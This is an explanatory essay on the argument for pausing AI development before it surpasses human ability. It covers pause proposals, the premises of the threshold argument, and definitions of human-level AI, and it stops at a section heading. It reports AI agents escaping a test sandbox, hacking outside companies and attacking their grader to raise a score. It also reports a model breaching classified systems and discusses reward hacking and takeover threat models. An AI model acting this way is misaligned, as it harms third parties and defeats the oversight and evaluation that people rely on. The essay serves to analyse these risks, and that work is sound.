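# The argument for pausing AI before it surpasses human ability

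## What a pause on AI would mean, and who has called for one

A pause on artificial intelligence (AI) would halt the building of more capable AI systems until stated conditions are met. Campaigners, researchers and some legislators have proposed various pauses since 2023, and some of them want a ban instead, which would prohibit a class of AI systems with no planned end. Their reasons include lost jobs, propaganda and cyberattacks. In an essay, Otto Barten and Joep Meindertsma, two campaigners for a pause, make a more specific argument about general ability, meaning competence across a broad range of cognitive tasks rather than at one task such as chess. They argue that people can hold an AI system in check while its general ability stays below the human level, because they can refuse to cooperate with it and because courts, regulators and rival organisations can correct what goes wrong.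 A system far enough above that level, they argue, would escape both checks.

How much weight the argument can bear depends partly on what an AI system is, and on how much its builders know about it.

### How developers build a general AI model

A general AI model gets its abilities from training rather than from rules that someone writes out. Engineers write one program that sets up a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and another that tunes those numbers. In the first stage of training, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word or word fragment. The training program measures the error, calculates which direction of change in each parameter would have reduced it, and shifts each parameter slightly that way. If θ stands for all the parameters and L(θ) for the error, one step replaces θ with θ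 − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the error grows fastest and η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

After training on trillions of words to guess what comes next, the network can write, translate, program and to some degree reason, because these skills help it guess correctly. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, and on tasks such as programming problems where a person or another program scores the result. This last method, called reinforcement learning, adjusts the network's parameters to make high-scoring results more likely.

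Training an AI model takes a great deal of computation, or compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. Compute matters to the pause debate because regulators can measure it before a model exists. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, said in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that most researchers regarded the total compute used in training as a good proxy for a model's power. But better training methods get more ability out of the same compute, so a limit set one year allows more capable models the next.

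Training produces a file of numbers, and developers cannot read a model's aims directly from it. (In this debate, "aim" need mean no more than a stable tendency to steer towards some outcome.) The training code is little help, since it shows only what the developers rewarded, and several different aims can earn the same reward. A model that scores well on programming tests may have learned to write software that works or only to write code that passes tests, and the two look identical until a case arises where code can pass the tests without working. Developers therefore have to infer a model's aims from its behaviour and, with partial success, from measurements of the activity inside the network.

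The gap matters more once a model can act. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and run in a loop. Given a goal, it picks an action, receives the result and picks the next action, often for hours with no person approving the steps. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its own agents had escaped a locked testing environment and reached the open internet. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they then hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, added in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents also tried to break into the "grader" that was evaluating them. He described similar, less severe incidents at his own company.

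Researchers distinguish two kinds of protection against such incidents. Control is the ability to understand, limit, correct, overrule and shut down a system, whatever it is trying to do. Alignment means making a system's aims and behaviour match what people intend, so that safety depends less on control. Both failed in the July incident, since the agents pursued a score by means nobody had asked for and escaped their locked environment. The incident did little economic damage, but Amodei worries about a swarm that is equally misaligned and more capable.

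These systems are also far more capable than the chatbots of 2023. In four years, as Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI models went from barely producing one line of working code to writing most of the software at the leading AI companies. By December 2026 they had made breakthroughs in research mathematics, and agents could find and exploit unknown flaws in real software. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, wrote in a comment attached to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of AI companies, that the leading laboratories were "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. AI also does more and more of the work of building its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and Amodei credits this process with most of a sharp acceleration since about the summer of 2026. If each generation of AI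 sped up the development of the next by enough, the result would be what researchers call an intelligence explosion.

### Restraint by one developer and by many

A pause and a ban are both forms of what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls capability restraint, which means deliberately slowing, steering or stopping growth in AI ability for the sake of safety. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. His *Paths and waystations in AI safety* lists the ability to do this as one of three "security factors". The other two are safety progress, the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely, and risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development would be.

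The factors depend on one another. Safety research takes time, and restraint gives a developer or a society more of it, but a pause in which nobody learns how to make AI safe doesn't reduce the danger. Without risk evaluation, nobody knows when to start or stop restraining. Some opponents of restraint accept that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only if it slows down. Carlsmith writes that their position for those scenarios amounts to "our plan is to die". He also rejects some advocates' view that people worried about AI should all but abandon technical safety work and campaign only for restraint.

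He then distinguishes restraint by a single actor from restraint by several. A developer that is ahead can "burn a lead", slowing down to spend more time on safety without falling behind. It can also drop out of the race and accept falling behind, because it judges the risk too high or refuses to be the one that causes a catastrophe. Axios reported that OpenAI paused its model training after the July incident, and in August the company said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, over cybersecurity concerns. But a developer can burn a lead only until its competitors catch up, and if it drops out, those still in the race go on creating the risk it was trying to avoid. Carlsmith therefore focuses mostly on collective restraint, in which several actors slow down together through an agreement, a regulator or a treaty. He is comparatively hopeful about regulation within one country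 and much less sure about arrangements between countries.

A pause whose conditions for ending are never met is in effect a ban. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* says there is a considerable chance of this happening if society adopts a pause at all, and cites existing bans that may never be lifted, including one concerning human genomes. The organisers of the best-known pause letter had cited the modification of inheritable human genes as an encouraging example of society hitting "pause".

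### What each call asked for

That letter was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, to include "all key actors", and to be imposed by governments if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared, externally audited safety protocols strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent academics in AI, signed, as did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and three researchers at Google's DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute now counts 31,810 signatures.

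The proposed six-month pause was narrower than many people thought. It would have let existing products stay on the market and most AI research continue. The Future of Life Institute described the target as "a very small pool of actors". The organisers did not expect six months to be enough time to set up the new regulators, audits and liability rules they wanted, but they hoped a pause would direct political will towards that work. Developers went on to train much larger models.

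PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, kept the line at GPT-4 and dropped the time limit. Its proposal, in the version of 9 October 2024, would stop the training of more powerful systems "until we know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control". A model counts as more powerful if it meets any one of three tests:

- it has more than 10^12 (a trillion) parameters;
- its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP;
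- its developers can expect its capabilities to exceed GPT-4's.

An inspector could check the first two before training starts, but the third requires a forecast. PauseAI wants every member state of the United Nations to sign a treaty, and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to approve large training runs and new deployments. The proposal does not cover narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. The group adds that alignment may be unsolvable, in which case nobody should ever train the more powerful systems. Because developers passed GPT-4 long ago, adopting the proposal at the end of 2026 would mean no longer training models like those already in use, which goes much further than freezing progress.

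The next large call set a higher threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* demands a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates the launch to 22 October 2025. Because the prohibition has conditions for lifting it, it is closer to a pause on one class of system than to the ban described in headlines. Russell, who signed this one too, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026).

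The signatories were politically much more diverse than in 2023. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, as well as Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the retired admiral Mike Mullen. The number of signatures is less clear, because the statement's own page shows 71,390 and the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters shows 134,015. On the second condition, the institute commissioned a poll of Americans. Hardin reports that 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

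In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. Manton (2026), in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, found this hard to take seriously from a company with billions of dollars coming in, since a pause would let that revenue continue while competitors stood still. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown "when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

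*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of 28 July, warned that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described tools for use if a slowdown "ever becomes necessary", and Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, defended the request as groundwork that must be laid in advance to be ready in time. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes". The signatories include Pachocki, Amodei, and the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines. One copy of the statement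 lists 1,171 names, and Willison (2026) saw 1,324 by 2 August.

Six weeks later, in September, Amodei wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, though "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

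This was a marked change of tone. In January, Amodei (2026) had complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some people in 2023 and 2024 "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". He still thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that researchers can learn a lot from current models, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. His point about alignment research is fair, but it answers only part of the 2023 letter, whose signatories also wanted time to develop auditing, regulation and liability law, none of which had to wait for better models.

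*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei within hours. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya replied that the plan would stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Campaigners thought it too weak. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, called pacing welcome but insufficient in *Statement* (2026), written during that month's UN General Assembly. He urged every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and halt the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". He was thus targeting a way of building AI, whereas the 2023 letter targeted models above a certain power. At the same assembly, 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern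 it. Proposals for binding law now include a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and the principles for legislation that Amodei published in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

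## The argument, premise by premise

The people who want a pause have never settled on one statement of why. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating jobs, complained that their critics give them "no standard argument to respond to". The closest they could find was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and they thought it offered parables and analogies in place of evidence. The argument from a threshold is nevertheless fairly easy to write out in steps:

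1. There is a level of general ability, near the human level, beyond which people can no longer control an AI system. This is the threshold.
2. Below the threshold people keep AI under control, because they can refuse to cooperate with it and because institutions can detect and correct its failures.
3. Above the threshold, refusal and institutions no longer suffice.
4. Nobody yet knows how to use alignment to make a system safe once people cannot control it.
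5. Developers may cross the threshold quickly, and nobody may be able to undo the crossing.
6. People could lose everything, including the survival of humanity.
7. Governments can bring about a halt, and the halt is worth its cost.

If all seven hold, developers should not take AI past the threshold until premise 4 stops being true.

Nobody has published the argument in exactly this form, and some advocates distrust lists of premises. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers's request for premises and a conclusion, describes the real grounds as "a probabilistic update based on many lines of evidence". The argument therefore doesn't require certainty about any single premise. If a developer crosses the threshold, the chance of disaster is the product of four probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones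 have come true: that people lose control of the system, that nobody has managed to align it, that nobody can undo the mistake, and that the result is catastrophic. Someone who puts each at 80% arrives at 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

Someone who puts each of the four premises at 56% still arrives at about a 10% risk of extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, call that level of risk unacceptable, noting that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. MIRI's *The Problem* reports that its research leaders put the chance of extinction, without an aggressive government response, at upward of 90%, which requires the four chances to average about 97%. To answer the argument, a sceptic therefore needs to hold that at least one premise is very unlikely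 or that the halt would do too much harm, not merely that each premise is doubtful.

### Four versions

TIME published Barten and Meindertsma's essay, *An AI Pause Is Humanity's Best Bet For Preventing Extinction*, on 20 July 2023. They offer a choice between pausing "at a safe level" and carrying on indefinitely, but they don't explain what makes the level safe. The two reasons in premise 2, refusal and institutional correction, are consistent with the essay but don't appear in it. The closest remark in the essay is that people are good at solving problems by trial and error when they get lots of tries.

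They are much more explicit about what lies above the threshold. They expect human-level AI to set off an intelligence explosion that ends in a superintelligence. It could hack much of the internet, surround people with a convincing false reality, or overcome their refusal without force by paying them to do what it needed.

Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates*, comes nearest to stating the whole argument. He writes that the risks from AI about as capable as the best systems at the time are "potentially manageable with good governance", which includes premise 2's point about institutions but not its point about refusal. He also makes the fullest case that a halt is worth the benefits it would give up, arguing that weaker systems could provide nearly all the benefits people really want. He grants that AI on a par with human experts might be manageable, because the world is already full of smart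 people with aims of their own and society more or less copes with them. But he worries that AI wouldn't stay at that level, because competition and self-improvement would push it further. He would therefore stop some way before the point where control fails.

Yudkowsky and Soares define the threshold by an AI's power, not by whether it matches human ability. In the book's definition, quoted by a commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI "Before" the threshold can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals. "After" it, the AI must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. MIRI advises against thinking in terms of human-level AI, since weak systems will have some skills far below people's and others far above.

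The book's online supplement contains something like premise 2, in an analogy about a co-worker called Bob. Before making Bob dictator of the country, someone could make him mock dictator of a town and see whether he abuses the position. But the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the job, so his good behaviour there proves little. Yudkowsky and Soares thus accept that people can hold a weaker system in check. They use the point to support premise 4, arguing that researchers can learn little about an AI that nobody can stop by testing one that people can stop.

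Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, also defines the line by power in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). He wants governments to prohibit autonomous systems able to overpower countries' national security institutions. The notes to a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, describe the target as AI that can "outsmart and overpower humans". Miotti doesn't claim that AI short of this is manageable, and he hardly discusses how quickly anyone might cross the line. He sees a ban as urgent because, as chips and algorithms improve, the resources needed to build superintelligence could within a few years become too small for anyone to monitor, which would make a ban hard to enforce.

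| Premise | Barten and Meindertsma | Aguirre | Yudkowsky and Soares | Miotti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A threshold near human level | Stated | Stated | Stated, by power rather than human level | Stated, by power rather than human level |
| 2. Control holds below it | Assumed | Stated, for institutions | Partly stated | Absent |
| 3. Control fails above it | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| 4. No known way to align | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |
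| 5. Quick and irreversible | Stated | Stated | Irreversible; speed not required | Barely discussed |
| 6. Everything at stake | Extinction | End of human rule, perhaps extinction | Extinction | Extinction |
| 7. A halt is feasible and worth it | Mostly feasibility | Both | Mostly feasibility | Mostly feasibility |

Defining the threshold by power makes premise 3 almost impossible to deny, because a system that can overpower every state is by definition one that no institution can control. But this definition gives a regulator nothing to measure in advance. *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) uses a similar threshold, the first point, "if there is one", at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. Where that point falls depends on the world as well as on the AI, for instance on how well people have defended their computer networks and on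 whether several AI systems would act together. A threshold defined by ability is easier to test for, but anyone who uses it has to show that control fails there.

Limits based on ability also go out of date. Barten and Meindertsma set theirs at GPT-4, which developers passed long ago. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra, a far more capable model, on 3 September 2026, the same day Sanders announced legislation to permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI.

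This doesn't refute premise 1, because the two authors never claimed that control would fail at GPT-4. They didn't know where the threshold was, so they reasonably put their stopping line some way below it. It has since become clear that they left a wide margin. Their advice is hard to apply now, because stopping today would mean stopping at systems they thought too risky to train.

Later proposals have moved the line in both directions. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, published in TIME in 2024, would not obstruct AI development for now, and its proponents would let government AI safety institutes decide when a pause must begin. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of the 2 × 10^25 that Aguirre gives for GPT-4, but let people keep using existing models. They chose a low limit partly to account for improvements in training methods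 and partly because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous.

### "Safe" and "correctable"

The phrase "a safe level" combines two separate claims. The first is that AI below the threshold won't do serious harm, and the second is that people can survive its failures and correct them.

The first claim is hard to maintain after 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies in July. Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, who heads the US National Security Agency, as confirming that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. But the rest of the Mythos story supports the second claim, because people recognised a dangerous capability and managed to switch it off. Anthropic withheld the model from wide release, and the Trump administration set up voluntary reviews of new models before their deployment. When Anthropic released a scaled-back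 version, the administration barred foreign nationals from using either model, and the company had to disable both. The process was disorderly, and Miotti thinks such measures fall far short of what superintelligence would require.

The argument needs only the second claim, because the reason for stopping at the threshold is that recovery is impossible beyond it. Harm can begin much earlier. Scher and colleagues write that AI could destabilise economies, trigger wars, help people make biological weapons and strengthen police states while it was still a tool. They judge that humanity could probably survive all of these, and they treat permanent disempowerment by AI as a different kind of loss. Even a failure in which an engineered disease killed a million people would count as correctable if enough of society remained to stop it from happening again.

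Separating the premises changes how to interpret an incident like July's. A campaigner who cites it as proof that AI has already escaped control is contradicting premise 2, and if the campaigner is right, AI development should have stopped some time ago. The incident is better evidence for premise 4, since nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to do what they did. An opponent of a pause does little to weaken the argument by pointing out that current AI already does damage without ending the world, because that follows from premise 2.

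People can also lose the ability to correct errors without noticing. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* gives the example of Viking 1, a NASA lander that operated on Mars for six years. Its engineers had built it to accept software updates by radio so that they could fix problems from Earth. In November 1982 they sent an update to manage its ageing battery, but the new software accidentally overwrote the instructions for pointing the antenna, and they never regained contact. Engineers may be able to fix many errors and still lose the project to a single error that stops them from making further fixes.

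With AI, those means include monitoring, an off switch that works, and officials willing to use it. MIRI expects officials to become less willing even if nothing malfunctions, because shutting AI down becomes more expensive as an economy grows more dependent on it. So premise 2 could fail without any AI system crossing the threshold.

### What happens when a premise fails

A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book identifies three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is (premise 4), whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity (premise 3), and what will happen before the first superhuman system (premise 2). A different answer to each would change the conclusion in a different way.

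The argument fails without premise 4. If developers knew how to align a system that they couldn't control, people could let it surpass human ability and expect it to do what they intended. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* sketches one way to align such a system, in which AI about as capable as people builds a slightly more capable successor that people can still trust, and the successor then does the same.

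Aguirre argues against such plans with a fable. A fern charms a first-grader into looking after it. The first-grader writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Aguirre thinks the company will do what the fern wants only to the extent that the people at the top happen to care about ferns. Nobody has yet tested all the way up such a chain whether loyalty weakens, as the fable assumes, or lasts, as the optimistic plan assumes.

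Solving alignment once wouldn't be enough either. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* points out that one friendly AI "does not necessarily stop other unfriendly ones", so every developer able to build such a system would have to use the solution, or somebody would have to stop those who didn't. Aguirre adds that even a perfectly obedient system could start a war, because rival states would feel threatened by whoever held it. Both reasons for restraint would hold even if premise 4 were false. Barten and Meindertsma would require more than solved alignment before development resumed, including a way to combine different people's values. A permanent ban like the one Sanders announced needs a stronger premise than that nobody yet knows how to align such a system.

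Dropping premise 2 has the opposite effect. If people can't reliably correct even today's AI, the argument supports stopping earlier, and pausing at the present level would not be safe. Governments might have to withdraw systems already in use.

If people can control systems smarter than themselves, premise 3 fails and they have no need to stop at the threshold. Barten and Meindertsma support the premise by comparing AI to Magnus Carlsen, whose chess wins people can predict without being able to predict his moves. A reader of the essay objected that the smarter side can still lose from a bad enough position. This reader could easily beat Stockfish, a chess program, if it started without its queen, and would lose to an angry bear despite having a PhD. Carlsen's opponents also know his record, but there is no record of conflicts between people and superior AI. The objection shows that premise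 3 needs evidence about the actual situation, including what an AI system could reach and what it would still need people to do, though it doesn't show that people would win.

Premise 1 makes two claims, that a threshold exists and that it lies near the human level. An alignment researcher disputes the first claim in the discussion under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The researcher expects a long sequence of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and each already in use, with no single "Game Day". Any growing tendency to act covertly would show up in failures well before a failure could kill everyone. If that is right, the argument supports careful pacing and close observation better than a fixed threshold.

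Another commenter replies that people can fix every failure they observe and still miss the one that matters, because nobody can test a monitoring system against an AI that could take over until such an AI exists. The researcher is right that failures show up along the way, but nobody knows how much the lessons from them will help later.

Another possibility is that the threshold exists but nobody can find it. Aaron Scher takes the cautious view in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, writing that "we also don't know where the line is" and that it would be better to stop now or fairly soon. Someone who places the threshold far above the human level would let development continue longer, though *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* warns that a late pause would be harder to enforce.

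Premise 5 also has two parts, speed and irreversibility, and the argument depends mostly on irreversibility. If people could go back after crossing the threshold and disliking the result, they could learn by trial and error, as they do with other technologies. If the change were slow but irreversible, they might have years to notice trouble, but they would still get only one attempt at crossing the threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares's case therefore doesn't depend on a sudden jump in ability.

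Premise 6 makes a halt look proportionate. Scher and colleagues concede that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, but make an exception for superintelligence because of what it could destroy. If the worst outcome were merely very bad, governments could weigh it against the cures and wealth that a delay would hold back, and ordinary licensing and liability rules might be enough.

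Premise 7 could be false even if the other six are true. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that a pause by the United States and China without global enforcement might last a couple of years. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, shows what a wider agreement could contain, though they say they are not policymakers and don't know international law well. If no such agreement is possible, a government that accepted the rest of the argument could not act on its conclusion, but it could still fund alignment research and build the means of enforcing a halt later.

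## What counts as human-level and smarter-than-human AI

Premise 1 places the threshold near the human level of general ability, but it isn't obvious that there is such a level. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, sees two problems with defining one. People differ enormously in their ability at any kind of mental work, so there is no single level to compare an AI system with. Intelligence also has many dimensions, so even if researchers defined a human level for each one, a system would be far above it in some and well below it in others.

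Most definitions meant to avoid these problems set the threshold by how well a system performs cognitive tasks. Campaigners and legislators increasingly set it by what a system could do to a government or to humanity. The two approaches can classify the same system differently, even one already on sale.

### Lines drawn by ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) traces the usual definition of superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. This bar is so high that it hardly matters which people the AI is compared with. But there is a wide gap between AI that equals people and superintelligent AI, and in the argument for a pause, the threshold falls somewhere in that gap.

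*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades AI systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing would be compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. Generality is whether it performs at that level across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, or only within a narrow set. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one does better than everyone. A general system gets the level it reaches on most tasks, so the chatbots of 2023 rated only "Emerging", about the level of an unskilled person, although they were already Competent at short essays.

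The percentiles address Aguirre's first problem by specifying which people a system is compared with. His second problem remains, because Morris and colleagues don't say which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass, only that the share is probably very high but probably not 100%. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel also object that the scale treats generality as all or nothing. They would grade it in five steps, by the number and variety of tasks a system masters.

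Morris and colleagues think "Competent" best matches most earlier ideas of artificial general intelligence (AGI), but they expect concerns about extreme risk to arise mostly at the top two levels of the scale. If they are right, the threshold for extreme risk is well above the ordinary human level, and "near" in premise 1 has to cover the gap between a median professional and one in the top 1%.

Hendrycks and colleagues instead compared AI with a single well-educated adult. They took ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognition, which psychologists derived from a century of test results, and gave each a weight of 10%. They call a system that scores 100% an AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, such as the name of someone it met the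 day before.

The total depends on how the marks are combined. If aᵢ is the share of available marks a system earns on ability i, its score is the average, (a₁ + a₂ + … + a₁₀)/10, so strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this can mislead, since a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia. Someone who thinks a mind is only as good as its weakest part would instead use the lowest of the ten numbers, which would give GPT-5 a score of zero. Counting only the abilities with full marks would give it two out of ten.

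The tests also leave out the capacity to act without supervision. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises the definition for not making clear whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when prompted. Aguirre, by contrast, defines full AGI as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, which so far only people have. He also requires it to do essentially all human cognitive work at or above the level of top experts, and acknowledges that no human being could pass. His AGI would therefore have to match something like a university full of leading experts, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues require it to match one educated adult.

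Autonomy matters in an argument about control because a system that only answers questions has few ways to resist anyone, but it is also the easiest of Aguirre's three properties to change. Morris and colleagues put it on a separate scale, from a person doing everything to an AI agent doing everything, and treat the level as a choice for designers and users. If a law based its threshold on autonomy, a customer who had never trained a model could push one past that threshold in an afternoon by connecting it to tools.

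### How uneven AI is in 2026

These definitions matter more because AI systems don't improve at everything together. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest set of problems in a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The best model scored about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025.

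Whether an AI system counts as human-level in medicine depends on which doctors it is compared with. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which an AI system called MAI-DxO and a group of doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system made the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the doctors, who could use reference materials. The doctors were generalists, and a hospital would normally send the hardest cases to specialists. MAI-DxO is well above the level of a general physician on such cases, but the study doesn't show that it would beat the right specialist in each case.

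Whether a model counts as human-level on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, depends on the software around it. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and goal by trial and error. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports two scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored at most 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, although people can solve every game. It scored 99.9% with software that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long conversations. In a run with this second setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

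Hendrycks and colleagues had described this kind of workaround a year earlier, in which engineers make up for a model's poor long-term memory by keeping a lot of text in its context window. They called it a "capability contortion" and thought it would break down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Astra's result shows that the method works on a bounded game, but doesn't show whether it would work on a job that lasts a year.

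ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It declined to call Astra an AGI because its games have fixed rules and clear goals. Models still trail people at judgements that are hard to score, such as which of two AI safety proposals is better. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton found that the best model agreed with experts on this task 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

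Gaps like these can close within months. R&D World reports that the leading models earlier in 2026 scored 0.5% or less on ARC-AGI-3. The fairest comparison, from TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is with Astra's immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the standard software, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

Because AI's abilities are uneven, a system that has caught up with people at its weakest ability will probably be far ahead of them at most others. A pause that began only when AI equalled people at everything would therefore begin with systems that were already superhuman at mathematics and probably at hacking. Pausing when AI first surpasses people at any task is no better, since pocket calculators surpassed people at arithmetic decades ago.

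### Is "smarter" a meaningful word?

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, goes further. He argues that "smarter than humans" is a "meaningless concept" because intelligence is "not a single dimension". If he is right, there is no threshold at which AI becomes smarter than humans.

Stuart Russell gives two replies in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). The first is that a machine might exceed people on every dimension that matters, which would make it smarter even by Kelly's standard. The second is that Kelly has shown only that intelligence is partially ordered. One mind is clearly ahead of another if it is at least as good in every ability and better in at least one. Most pairs of minds can't be ranked this way, but the comparison is still meaningful for the pairs that can.

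Russell also replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, so by Kelly's reasoning nobody could call people smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees survive only because people allow it. An AI system could have similar power over people while still being worse than them at some things.

Kelly also overstates how independent the dimensions are. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) says that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using this research. AI systems show a related pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which many abilities correlated strongly with the compute developers used in pretraining, the first stage of training. A single score is therefore informative about a model,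 though less so than GPT-5's ten separate scores.

Kelly's objection succeeds against one version of premise 1, in which a system becomes uncontrollable by crossing the human level at a particular moment, because there is no such moment. But the chimpanzee example suggests that the argument doesn't need one. Humans gained power over chimpanzees through a few abilities, including language and cooperation in large groups, and people designing a pause would need to identify the equivalent abilities for AI.

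### Lines drawn by power

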